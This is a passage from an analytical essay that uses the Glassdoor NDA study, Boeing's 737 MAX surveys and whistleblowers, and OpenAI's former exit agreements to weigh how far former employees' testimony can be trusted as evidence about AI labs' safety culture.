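An anonymous star rating takes little effort to give, even though Glassdoor asks reviewers to confirm an email address and promises to look at every post before publishing it. Complaints to a government agency are stronger evidence, so the 2022 paper also counted sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination. These charges rose 26% in the three states compared with the others. Charges by men rose 33% and charges by women rose 16%, but the economists could not distinguish the increase for women from no change, partly because women's charges had already risen the year before. The data have no breakdown by industry, so the paper could not also compare industries, as it did for the ratings, and other harassment laws of the same period could be responsible for the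 increase.

Sockin and colleagues also counted workplace inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, carried out after a complaint. They estimated a 43% rise, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change, and the pandemic had given workers new things to complain about. In the published paper's abstract, they cite only the reviews as evidence.

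In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang compared individual facilities in states that restricted the agreements with facilities elsewhere, before and after the laws, and found a significant rise in OSHA inspections triggered by whistleblowers. This is better evidence that workers had been withholding information than longer "cons" sections in employer reviews, because a worker who calls in an inspector expects the complaint to be checked.

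Holstead, Huang and Pinto, in *Employee Non‐Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that firms in the states with new laws also received more news coverage than comparable firms, particularly about legal issues and corporate social responsibility. The articles were more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. Investors evidently learned something from the articles beyond old grudges. This may be the most relevant result for AI labs, whose former employees tend to speak to reporters rather than post on Glassdoor.

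It is harder to say whether bad reviews predict later misconduct. Dube and Zhu (2021) found that firms improved their social responsibility scores after negative reviews appeared, particularly on employee relations and diversity. However, Koenraadt and colleagues (2025) found that negative reviews led to fewer OSHA inspections and no improvement in safety measures. Perhaps workers who have vented online feel less need to call an inspector. Inspections are also a poor measure of misconduct, and a review that prompts a firm to reform will look like a false alarm when compared with the firm's later record.

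### A few hundred specialists

Many people could have written a typical Glassdoor review, but a frontier lab may have only a few hundred people who know how it tests its models, most of them well paid and known to each other.

For former AI lab employees, contracts probably suppress more than 0.16 stars' worth of criticism. If everyone at a lab has signed an agreement, the share s is 1 rather than 0.6, and the formula gives 0.27 stars, or 0.37 with California's figure alone. This goes beyond the data, since no industry in the study had a share above about 70%. It also assumes that everyone faces the same penalty. A Glassdoor reviewer mostly risks a lawyer's letter or a bad reference, whereas OpenAI's non-disparagement terms put some former employees' equity at risk. The laws released workers only from silence about unlawful conduct, so even in California the estimate doesn't include whatever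 the contracts still suppress.

A similar law might still have little effect on lab employees. Rushing a safety test before a launch is usually lawful, so the three laws would not protect a former employee who described it. Ordinary workers also became more critical of lawful practices, but probably because few of them knew exactly what they had signed. Someone with millions of dollars at stake is more likely to have asked a lawyer, who would have told them that the law did not cover their complaint.

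The finding that people hide less when the law protects them is of little use for understanding labs, because leaving out a job title would do little to hide a lab employee whose account already identifies her. The study does suggest that protection against retaliation matters more than a promise of anonymity, though it can't separate the effects of the two parts of the laws.

The complaint results are the least applicable to AI labs. OSHA inspectors look for hazards to workers, and they can compare a machine guard with a written standard. Lab employees worry mostly about harm to people outside the company, and no comparable standard sets how many days a lab should spend testing a model.

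A single lab has too few reviewers for anyone to repeat the Glassdoor study there. Ratings within one firm typically have a standard deviation of about 1.16 stars. To estimate the change in average rating with a margin of error of 0.16 stars, a researcher would need roughly 400 reviews from before the contracts changed and another 400 from after.

Researchers would therefore have to borrow a correction from other industries, for example by subtracting 0.16 stars from the rating of every lab that uses such contracts. A uniform correction would be wrong if silence helps bad employers more than good ones, because the worse labs would need a larger one. But researchers couldn't identify the worse labs without the accurate ratings they were trying to produce.

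## Boeing: insiders' warnings, staff surveys and known accidents

The Glassdoor study suggests that contracts had kept workers quiet, but it can't show whether the workers were right about their employers. Boeing has the evidence needed to check that: outspoken former employees, surveys of the people who stayed, and investigated accidents.

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157. In both cases a software feature called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set MCAS off, and most pilots did not know it existed.

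The fullest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgments of Boeing's motives therefore deserve some caution, but much of its evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and presentations.

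### The 2016 survey

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's work on its behalf. Boeing pays these delegates, but when they act for the FAA they are supposed to ignore Boeing's schedule and budget. In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed them and received more than 520 replies. According to the House Committee, 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of working for both Boeing and the FAA.

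Tangel and Pasztor (2019), Wall Street Journal reporters who saw a summary of the survey, add that 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported pressure. More than 80%, however, were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with such concerns. Neither account gives a response rate, but later surveys of the same group went to about 1,000 people. If the group was that size in 2016, roughly half of it replied.

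When members of Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39%, he answered that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Both figures can be correct, because people can know how to report a manager and still be afraid to. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, said the company regularly trained managers in how to treat delegates, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. A board member who led an internal review said it had found no sign that pressure had compromised safety.

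The survey covered all of Boeing's airliner programmes, and the published results don't single out the MAX or MCAS. A reader in 2016 would have learned that many delegates felt pressured, but not which plane to worry about. Outsiders could not read this evidence from current staff until after both crashes, when an insider leaked it to the committee. Bloomberg reports that it was not among the documents Boeing had formally handed over.

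### Two managers who left

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in North Charleston, South Carolina, retired in 2017 after 32 years with the company. He had complained that Boeing was losing track of defective parts, and an FAA review that year confirmed that the plant could not account for at least 53 of them. In 2019 he told the BBC that workers under pressure had knowingly fitted substandard parts, and that tests suggested a quarter of the plane's emergency oxygen systems might fail. Boeing denied putting unsafe parts on planes and said it had removed some faulty oxygen bottles before they reached any aircraft. Barnett was still pursuing a retaliation case against Boeing when he died in March 2024.

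The FAA also alleged that Boeing had put undue pressure on delegates at the same plant over several years. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million to settle the matter. The settlement is weaker evidence than a finding would be, and the case concerned other employees, but it makes Barnett's account of the plant more believable.

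Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer who had commanded a squadron, was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 assembly factory in Renton, Washington. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside the factory and that the workforce was exhausted. He warned that schedule pressure was leading employees to skip established processes, "deliberately or unconsciously", and asked Campbell to stop the production line while workers caught up. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that Boeing was trying to make sure people took time off.

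Pierson got a meeting only after five more weeks and another email. By his account, he told Campbell that the military would stop work in such conditions, and Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept raising production, and Pierson retired on 1 August.

After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Muilenburg, to Boeing's lawyers and, on 19 February 2019, to every member of the board. The second plane crashed less than three weeks later. He then wrote to the board again and to federal agencies, and in December 2019 he testified to Congress. He repeated what he had said as an employee and added that production mistakes might have contributed to the crashes, which he could not have claimed before they happened.

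### What the records confirmed

Pierson's emails survive, so the record of his June 2018 warnings does not depend on his memory. Other people described the same conditions. The Seattle Times reported that the factory was about 26,600 jobs behind schedule on 30 August 2018 and about 31,000 by the first week of September. Workers told the paper that they had asked for a pause and that managers had refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price. Muilenburg later confirmed to Congress that Boeing had not reduced the production rate in response to Pierson.

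Investigators did not confirm Pierson's suspicion about the crashes. The House Committee, which praised his testimony, found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash. Boeing called the suggested link "completely unfounded" and said that Pierson had given no specific information about any defect. It also said that its executives had discussed his concerns in detail on both occasions. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had added some quality checkpoints and reported back to Pierson, but Pierson says he never received a report.

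Boeing is right that Pierson did not identify a defect, but he did describe conditions that make defects more likely. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that workers at Renton had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place. That gives his general worry some support, but Boeing built that plane about five years after his warning, so his emails are weak evidence about how the factory worked by then.

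The earliest warning about the actual cause came from current employees. In June 2016 Boeing engineers asked what a faulty sensor reading would do to MCAS and whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues largely dismissed the questions or dealt with them inadequately. One person who raised concerns was a delegate but did not pass them on to the FAA. Pierson had no part in designing the MAX and did not know about the flaws in MCAS.

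| Evidence | Date | Time before the first crash | What it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' questions | June 2016 | 28 months | The fault behind both crashes |
| Survey of delegates | November 2016 | 23 months | Widespread pressure across airliner programmes |
| Pierson's first email | June 2018 | under 5 months | Fatigue and skipped processes at one factory |

Barnett's complaints concerned a different aircraft, so they don't belong in this comparison. Pierson's warning came last, and it was more specific than the survey but less specific than the engineers' questions. He reported how tired the mechanics at Renton were, which the survey could not show because it went only to delegates. He also gave a number of planes, a date and the name of the manager he had told, while the survey gave percentages that nobody could trace to an event.

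But he had supplied most of this before he left, and leaving mainly changed whom he could tell. Barnett, too, had raised problems while he still worked for Boeing. The engineers who spotted the MCAS fault never criticized the company publicly, and their questions came to light because Congress could demand documents. Former employees are useful more for what they saw than for having left, and someone who worked in a different part of the company from the most dangerous problem may miss it.

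The most valuable thing a researcher can ask former AI lab employees for may be something they wrote before they left. Later resentment or events can't have changed an email from that time, although a nondisclosure agreement might prevent the employee from sharing it.

### Later surveys of the same staff

Boeing surveyed its delegates again in 2019, and in 2022 it hired Integrity Lab, a firm run by the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes, to survey them.

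| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 60% | 71% |
| Experienced or perceived interference | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Concerned about retaliation | 37.1% | 24.1% |

These figures are from Aviation Week. A Seattle Times article, carried on AviationPros as *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, gives 44% for undue pressure in 2019, perhaps because the figure comes from a differently worded question. In 2022, 49% of respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, 6% thought it was getting worse and the rest saw no change.

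The improvement is hard to interpret because Boeing changed both the surveyor and the questions. Some staff also didn't reply, although Boeing's response rates were higher than the 30–40% that Soltes says is typical for surveys like these. If none of the people who ignored the 2019 survey had experienced interference, the true share was about 24%, and if all of them had, it was about 64%. For 2022 the same calculation gives 10% and 39%. The ranges overlap, so the true share may not have fallen, but only if the people who didn't reply were very different from those who did.

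The group surveyed had also changed. Many experienced engineers left during the pandemic, and the FAA complained in 2021 that Boeing was appointing younger employees without the necessary expertise. Soltes found that people who perceived interference mostly cited examples from the past. If those who remembered the worst interference were more likely to leave, their departure alone would have improved the score, as at the hypothetical lab of 100 people. Asking the engineers who left about interference would help test this.

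### The 2024 expert panel

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The results appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024. The 24 panel members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, from assembly workers to a Boeing board member.

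The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Boeing's executives described a "safety journey", with new policies, training and an online portal called Speak Up where employees could report problems confidentially. Many employees could not explain these programmes, doubted they would last and did not trust the portal to keep them anonymous. They preferred to tell their own manager, but the panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised that way. Some employees were afraid to complain because the managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also end up investigating complaints from their own teams.

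The panel credited Boeing with reorganising the delegates so that managers had fewer chances to interfere, but found that managers could still retaliate, for example when setting salaries or ranking people for furlough (temporary unpaid leave). It also calculated that product safety had determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

Airways reports a similar split in a company-wide survey, in which 42% of employees had confidence in senior leaders but a majority thought their direct managers were effective. Staff who stay can evidently be quite critical of their employer, or at least of its senior leaders.

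The FAA panel gave no response rates for the seven surveys, and it mostly attributed views to "many" or "some" interviewees without giving numbers. Two of its members represented the unions whose surveys it used. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which probably made them more guarded, so the interviews may understate the discontent. The panel described its interviewees as employees and apparently did not seek out people who had left, though it worried that experienced staff were leaving.

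The panel had one advantage over Pierson and Barnett. It could ask people at every level and at six sites about the same topics, and so learn that executives and workers disagreed about the same programmes. A former employee can usually describe only one side of such a disagreement. According to The New York Times' *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report* (2024), Boeing said it supported the panel's work and had taken important steps, but had "more work to do". The FAA later announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

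### Critics of companies that had no accident

If two planes hadn't crashed, few people would have heard of Pierson, a manager who complained about problems at the factory one summer and then retired. Anyone who judges former employees by cases like Boeing's will therefore overestimate how well their warnings predict accidents.

In a hypothetical group of 100 manufacturers, five go on to have a serious accident. Former staff had publicly alleged a bad safety culture at four of those five and at 19 of the other 95. Critics therefore gave warning before 80% of the accidents, but only four of the 23 companies they criticized, or 17%, had one. Books and congressional inquiries nearly always start from the accidents, so they can show the first percentage but not the second.

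The best test would be a plant where former staff alleged a bad culture and a thorough inspection found a good one. Well-documented cases are hard to find, partly because factories that turn out to be fine rarely get long public reports. Even a clean inspection would not settle whether the culture was good. Tangel and Pasztor report that the FAA interviewed dozens of Boeing's delegates around the time of the 2016 survey and concluded that they understood well how to report undue pressure. That finding could easily have reassured an outsider about Boeing shortly before the MAX went on the market.

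Boeing's surveys allow a weaker test, because some of their figures can be compared with those of other organisations. Soltes says that about 20% of employees at a typical large multinational fear retaliation. At Boeing, 29% of delegates feared consequences in 2016, and 24% were concerned about retaliation in 2022. If the questions were comparable, Boeing was worse than average, but the gap is too small to distinguish it from many companies whose products have not killed anyone. Soltes was working for Boeing when he made the comparison. The FAA's own staff were no more confident. In a draft survey of its safety employees in 2020, 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why people don't report safety issues.

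Fear of speaking up is therefore so common that a former employee's report of it is weak evidence of how their company compares with others. A researcher could learn more by recording warnings about AI labs as former employees make them, including warnings about labs where nothing has gone wrong, and noting which specific claims later records confirm.

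## OpenAI's exit agreements and the rules that followed

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing pay they had already earned. Researchers may therefore have missed warnings that former staff were not free to give.

### What the papers required

Departing OpenAI employees received a general release, in which the signer gives up legal claims against an employer. Such releases are common in American business, but OpenAI's went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a late May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. The signer agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises became liable for any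 damages OpenAI suffered, without limit.

According to the post, OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017. The post also claims that the agreements barred former staff from doing anything that might lower the company's value, which could include supporting regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the clause only stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. His narrower reading seems more natural, since the clause lists employees, suppliers, vendors and investors.

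Most of the pressure came from equity, a stake in the company that staff receive as part of their pay. It vests in instalments, and people normally keep what has vested when they leave. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) explains that equity often makes up most of a tech employee's compensation, because people accept a lower salary in the hope of a large gain later. At OpenAI, anyone who refused to sign the release, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. In two cases that the news site Vox examined, departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign. Former staff could also sell their equity only when OpenAI organised a sale, and the company's documents let it exclude people from those sales.

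People who refused OpenAI's terms could lose money they thought they already had. Far more of them would have signed than if OpenAI had offered extra money for silence, because refusing that offer would have left them no worse off.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, did not sign his exit agreement. He expected this to cost him his stake in the company, which AIWI reports was about $2 million. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary from the following month, called on OpenAI to return it. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anybody's vested equity and never will, so he apparently lost nothing. His refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he later said about the company, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. It is only weak evidence that he was right, since sincere people can be mistaken. His willingness to lose the money was also unusual. If speaking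 costs most of a family's wealth, the few who speak will be people with very strong views or plenty of other money.

### How the terms became public

The secrecy clause kept the arrangement hidden for years. Most people who knew about it had promised not to mention it, and employees saw the papers only when they resigned. Kokotajlo had not signed, so he could tell people about the choice he had faced.

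On 17 May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that she had seen the agreement. In her central passage, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), she explained that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, that the provision for doing so should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it.

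Piper then published documents that Altman and other executives had signed. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this as a sign that he did know about the terms. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though busy executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. Whether he knew made little difference to former staff, who had to decide what to do based on what the papers threatened.

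OpenAI emailed former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual. *OpenAI Fallout* notes that Bloomberg confirmed this. A commenter there objected that nobody had confirmed that every former employee got the email, and that anyone who hadn't received it could not say so.

The emails also differed. In some, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. One person who worked there in 2017 received a narrower version, which lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning it. This person said nothing in public until OpenAI's HR department gave explicit permission. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who leads research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was unsure of her email's legal status. Under the agreement, only a document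 signed by both sides could change the terms.

Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier had since told her they had been released, and nobody had told her otherwise. But people who signed before 2019 might have to ask for a release, and mutual non-disparagement agreements still stood. She believed these covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the people who left to lead Anthropic. If so, some of those best placed to judge OpenAI, perhaps including Dario Amodei, may still be bound not to criticise it.

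### Similar terms at Anthropic

In mid-2024 a LessWrong contributor, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this.

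The contributor objected that the agreements had clearly forbidden people from saying they had signed. In a follow-up, McCandlish said that everyone could now do so, whatever the earlier terms, but that Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements.

The two labs' terms probably silenced different people. OpenAI's applied to most people who left with equity. Anthropic's were in severance agreements, which employers usually offer to staff they have dismissed or laid off, so people who resigned over safety would mostly have remained free to speak. One person who left Anthropic in June 2023 reported never being offered such terms. Anthropic has not said how many people signed.

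### What silence can show

The agreements combined three restrictions, which damage different kinds of evidence.

| Restriction | What a former employee can't do | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality about the work | Reveal unpublished facts, good or bad | Details that would let them check testimony |
| Non-disparagement | Criticise the company, even with public facts | Low ratings, while high ones remain |
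| Secrecy about the agreement | Mention having signed it | Any way to tell who is holding back |

Confidentiality can hide both good and bad news, such as an unannounced delay for safety testing or a test that managers cut short, but a ban on criticism hides only bad news. Contented former employees can still give the lab five out of five, while discontented ones have to decline to answer, which inflates the average. Silence seems to have inflated ratings on Glassdoor too.

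Suppose two labs each have 100 former employees. At the first, 40 of them think the safety culture is poor, but the lab bans them from criticizing it and only one in 20 of those 40 speaks out. At the second, eight think the safety culture is poor, there is no ban, and one in four of those eight speaks out. Each lab then has two public critics, although five times as many former employees of the first lab think its safety culture is poor.

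*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement. Five had publicly reported being released from it. The paper proposed a remedy modelled on warrant canaries, which are statements on some companies' websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. The companies delete the statement if they receive one. Under the proposal, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so, and silence from the others would be stronger evidence that they were still bound.

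A person's silence is strong evidence that they still can't criticise OpenAI only if most people who are free to do so say they are free. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a particular person still can't criticise the company. If 90% of free people announce their freedom, that person's silence raises the chance to about 91%. If only 1% do, which is roughly the rate if OpenAI had released nearly all of the 500, silence raises it to 50.3%. The experience of the former employee from 2017 shows why free people may say nothing.

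It would also be wrong to treat everyone who stayed silent as a suppressed critic. Barnes, who signed, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the ban did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and legal advice later suggested that it was probably unenforceable. According to Whistleblower Network News, Vox's anonymous sources only partly blamed the exit terms for OpenAI staff's reluctance to talk. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether its safety culture was good or bad.

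The post listed former OpenAI staff who may have signed and whose jobs involved judging AI labs, through safety evaluations or AI policy work, including some in senior government roles. Several of those originally listed replied that they had never signed. Hilton thought OpenAI's use of the agreements was highly inappropriate, but he doubted that the others felt constrained in their official duties, because such jobs already discourage publicly attacking companies. Another commenter replied that outsiders can't tell whether an official is quiet because of their own views or because of a contract. Anyone who recruits experts to evaluate the labs should therefore ask them about such agreements too.

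In principle, researchers could repeat the Glassdoor study by comparing what the same people said before and after OpenAI withdrew its terms in May 2024. But several members of its safety staff resigned that month, including Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control far more capable AI. If criticism increased afterward, the withdrawal, the resignations and the news coverage could each explain it.

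### The letter and the complaint

Thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. It asked AI companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them to support open criticism as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

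| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave theirs. This fits the idea that people speak more freely after they leave, though the numbers are tiny. The split between labs is less informative. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, but people tend to recruit former colleagues to sign, and OpenAI's exit terms were in the news.

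A signature on the letter also doesn't show how the signer judged their own lab. Neel Nanda, the current Google DeepMind employee who signed, had previously worked at Anthropic and said he had nothing to warn about at either company. Kokotajlo, who also signed, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AI as capable as people, in a remark to the New York Times quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

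The following month the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower payments. SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. If the allegations were accurate, the agreements could have kept information from regulators as well as from the public.

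### What the labs say in 2026

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI answered that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosure but exempt reports made internally or to regulators. It no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except in mutual agreements with particular people. A second company, apparently Anthropic, answered that its agreements contain no such restrictions. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing, saying nothing had changed since the previous year.

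These answers don't always match the institute's reading of the policies. OpenAI claimed to fully protect disclosure to outsiders, in answer to a question that covered both journalists and regulators, but added that its policy specifically protects disclosure to law-enforcing agencies. The institute scored it 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosure to the public. Anthropic and Meta were the only other companies that answered this part of the survey. One of them also claimed full protection, but neither scored above 0. A former employee who relied on a survey answer before talking to a reporter could have less protection than they expected and lose money as a result.

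OpenAI also left former employees off its list of people its policy protects from retaliation, while Anthropic and Meta included them. The omission may be an oversight, since OpenAI's answer to another question implies that former employees can use most of its reporting channels.

Meta's policy covers former staff, but it scored 0 on whether it exempts safety concerns from nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. An arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging Meta, with fines of $50,000 per breach. She did not work on AI, but Meta's AI researchers will have noticed what happened to her.

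In other ways the policies are broader than any law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta said their staff can report pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns, which comes close to a complaint about culture. But none of the nine companies scored above 0 for monitoring retaliation after an investigation ends, so outsiders don't know how well the companies keep their promises.

The institute counts few public leaks as a sign of a good reporting culture, reasoning that a healthy company settles problems internally. The index found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Their staff may have had nothing to report, or they may have had no safe way to report problems. All three companies still received an F for governance and accountability.

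### Which laws cover people who have left

Whistleblower law could override the contracts, but mostly for a narrow kind of statement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called whistleblower protections a key way to learn more than developers disclose. California passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, later that year. Illinois legislators have since passed SB 315, which has similar whistleblower terms.

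| Rule | Does it cover former staff? | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | It refers to employees and does not mention former ones | Reports of specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of violations of the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Yes | Reports of violations of federal law, or of failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
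| EU Whistleblowing Directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to breaches of that Act | Yes | Reports of breaches of EU law, and public disclosure in limited circumstances |

SB 53 also protects only some staff, namely employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and monthly updates on any investigation. It may also invalidate an exit agreement that blocks protected reports, but it is unclear how much this helps someone who has already left.

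The European directive is more favorable to former employees. It protects people who report what they learned in a past job, and no contract can waive that protection. They may go to the press if official channels have failed to act, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

None of these rules protects someone simply for judging a lab's safety culture. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI sprints from launch to launch would not identify a specific and substantial danger under SB 53. He would have a better case if he could show that a particular launch broke OpenAI's published safety framework, because the law requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The 2024 Right to Warn letter raised the same difficulty, arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

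American labour law offers some protection. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise, ruled against severance agreements that broadly ban criticism and forbid discussion of their terms. But the ruling did not protect supervisors, and it concerned workers' right to act together over their conditions of work. A lab could argue that how long it tests a model is not one of those conditions.

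### Pressures that remain

Removing the clauses does not make former employees free to speak. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements were one of the biggest obstacles to criticism, bigger than non-disparagement terms, because they cover nearly everything an insider knows that outsiders don't. She also pointed to the informal power of labs, which can be less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. She noted that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. This preference keeps careful people out of the public debate even if they aren't afraid of the labs.

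Unsold shares put pressure on former employees even when nobody threatens to cancel them. Barnes wanted to sell hers to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, but she had to wait because chances to sell were rare, and OpenAI did not let her donate them or give them to a colleague. She pledged 80% of the equity to charity in 2021 and eventually sold it all. If a former employee has $2 million in unsold shares and sees a 5% chance that criticism would exclude them from future sales, criticizing OpenAI carries an expected loss of up to $100,000. *OpenAI Exodus* therefore asked OpenAI to promise in writing that all current and former employees could take part in future sales.

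The small size of the field adds to the pressure, because someone who leaves one frontier lab may well want a job at another, or at an organisation that needs the labs' cooperation to test their models. Barnes thought signing the agreement had affected her mainly because she wanted labs to trust her with confidential information. No law can prevent this kind of caution, and it is probably strongest among the people who know enough to give a useful rating.

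Researchers can at least ask former employees about these pressures. They should record when each person left, which agreements they signed, whether the lab has released them from those agreements, whether they still hold shares and whether their current work depends on the lab. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 should have the chance to answer again if they have since been released.

Barnes also favoured an idea from Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, that avoids some of these problems. A lab would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability, and let employees publicly attach anonymous caveats or contradictions. Disputing a statement the lab had already published may reveal less than giving a full account. However, labs would have to agree to this, and they would have less reason to if they had something to hide.

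## Former OpenAI employees who disagree

OpenAI no longer bans most of its former staff from criticising it, and enough of them have described its treatment of safety that their accounts can be compared like those of a panel of raters. The eight people discussed here left between February 2024 and October 2026. Four resigned, one left after OpenAI closed her team, and OpenAI fired the other three. All eight chose to speak in public, so they can't be taken as representative of OpenAI's former staff, but their accounts can show whether people who worked at the same company describe it in the same way.

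| Person | Role and tenure | How they left | Later job or other stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Safety researcher, three years to February 2024 | Resigned | Signed the 2024 open letter asking labs to allow criticism |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the superalignment team, 2021 to May 2024 | Resigned | Joined Anthropic within weeks |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy and safety planning, 2021 to late 2024 | Left after OpenAI closed her team | Joined Eleos AI, a nonprofit |
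| Calvin French-Owen | Engineer on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, May 2024 to June 2025 | Resigned to make a fresh start | Said he might return |
| David Robinson | Led the writing of safety reports, three and a half years to autumn 2026 | Resigned | None reported |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang | Safety research teams, to about the start of October 2026 | OpenAI fired them | In dispute with OpenAI |

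Some of their claims are much easier to check than others.

| Person | Main claim | What could settle it | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Access records and security reviews from his time there | Said in 2026, about similar complaints, that it invests heavily in security |
| Leike | Safety lost out to products, and his team lacked computing power | The team's actual share of computing power | Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do |
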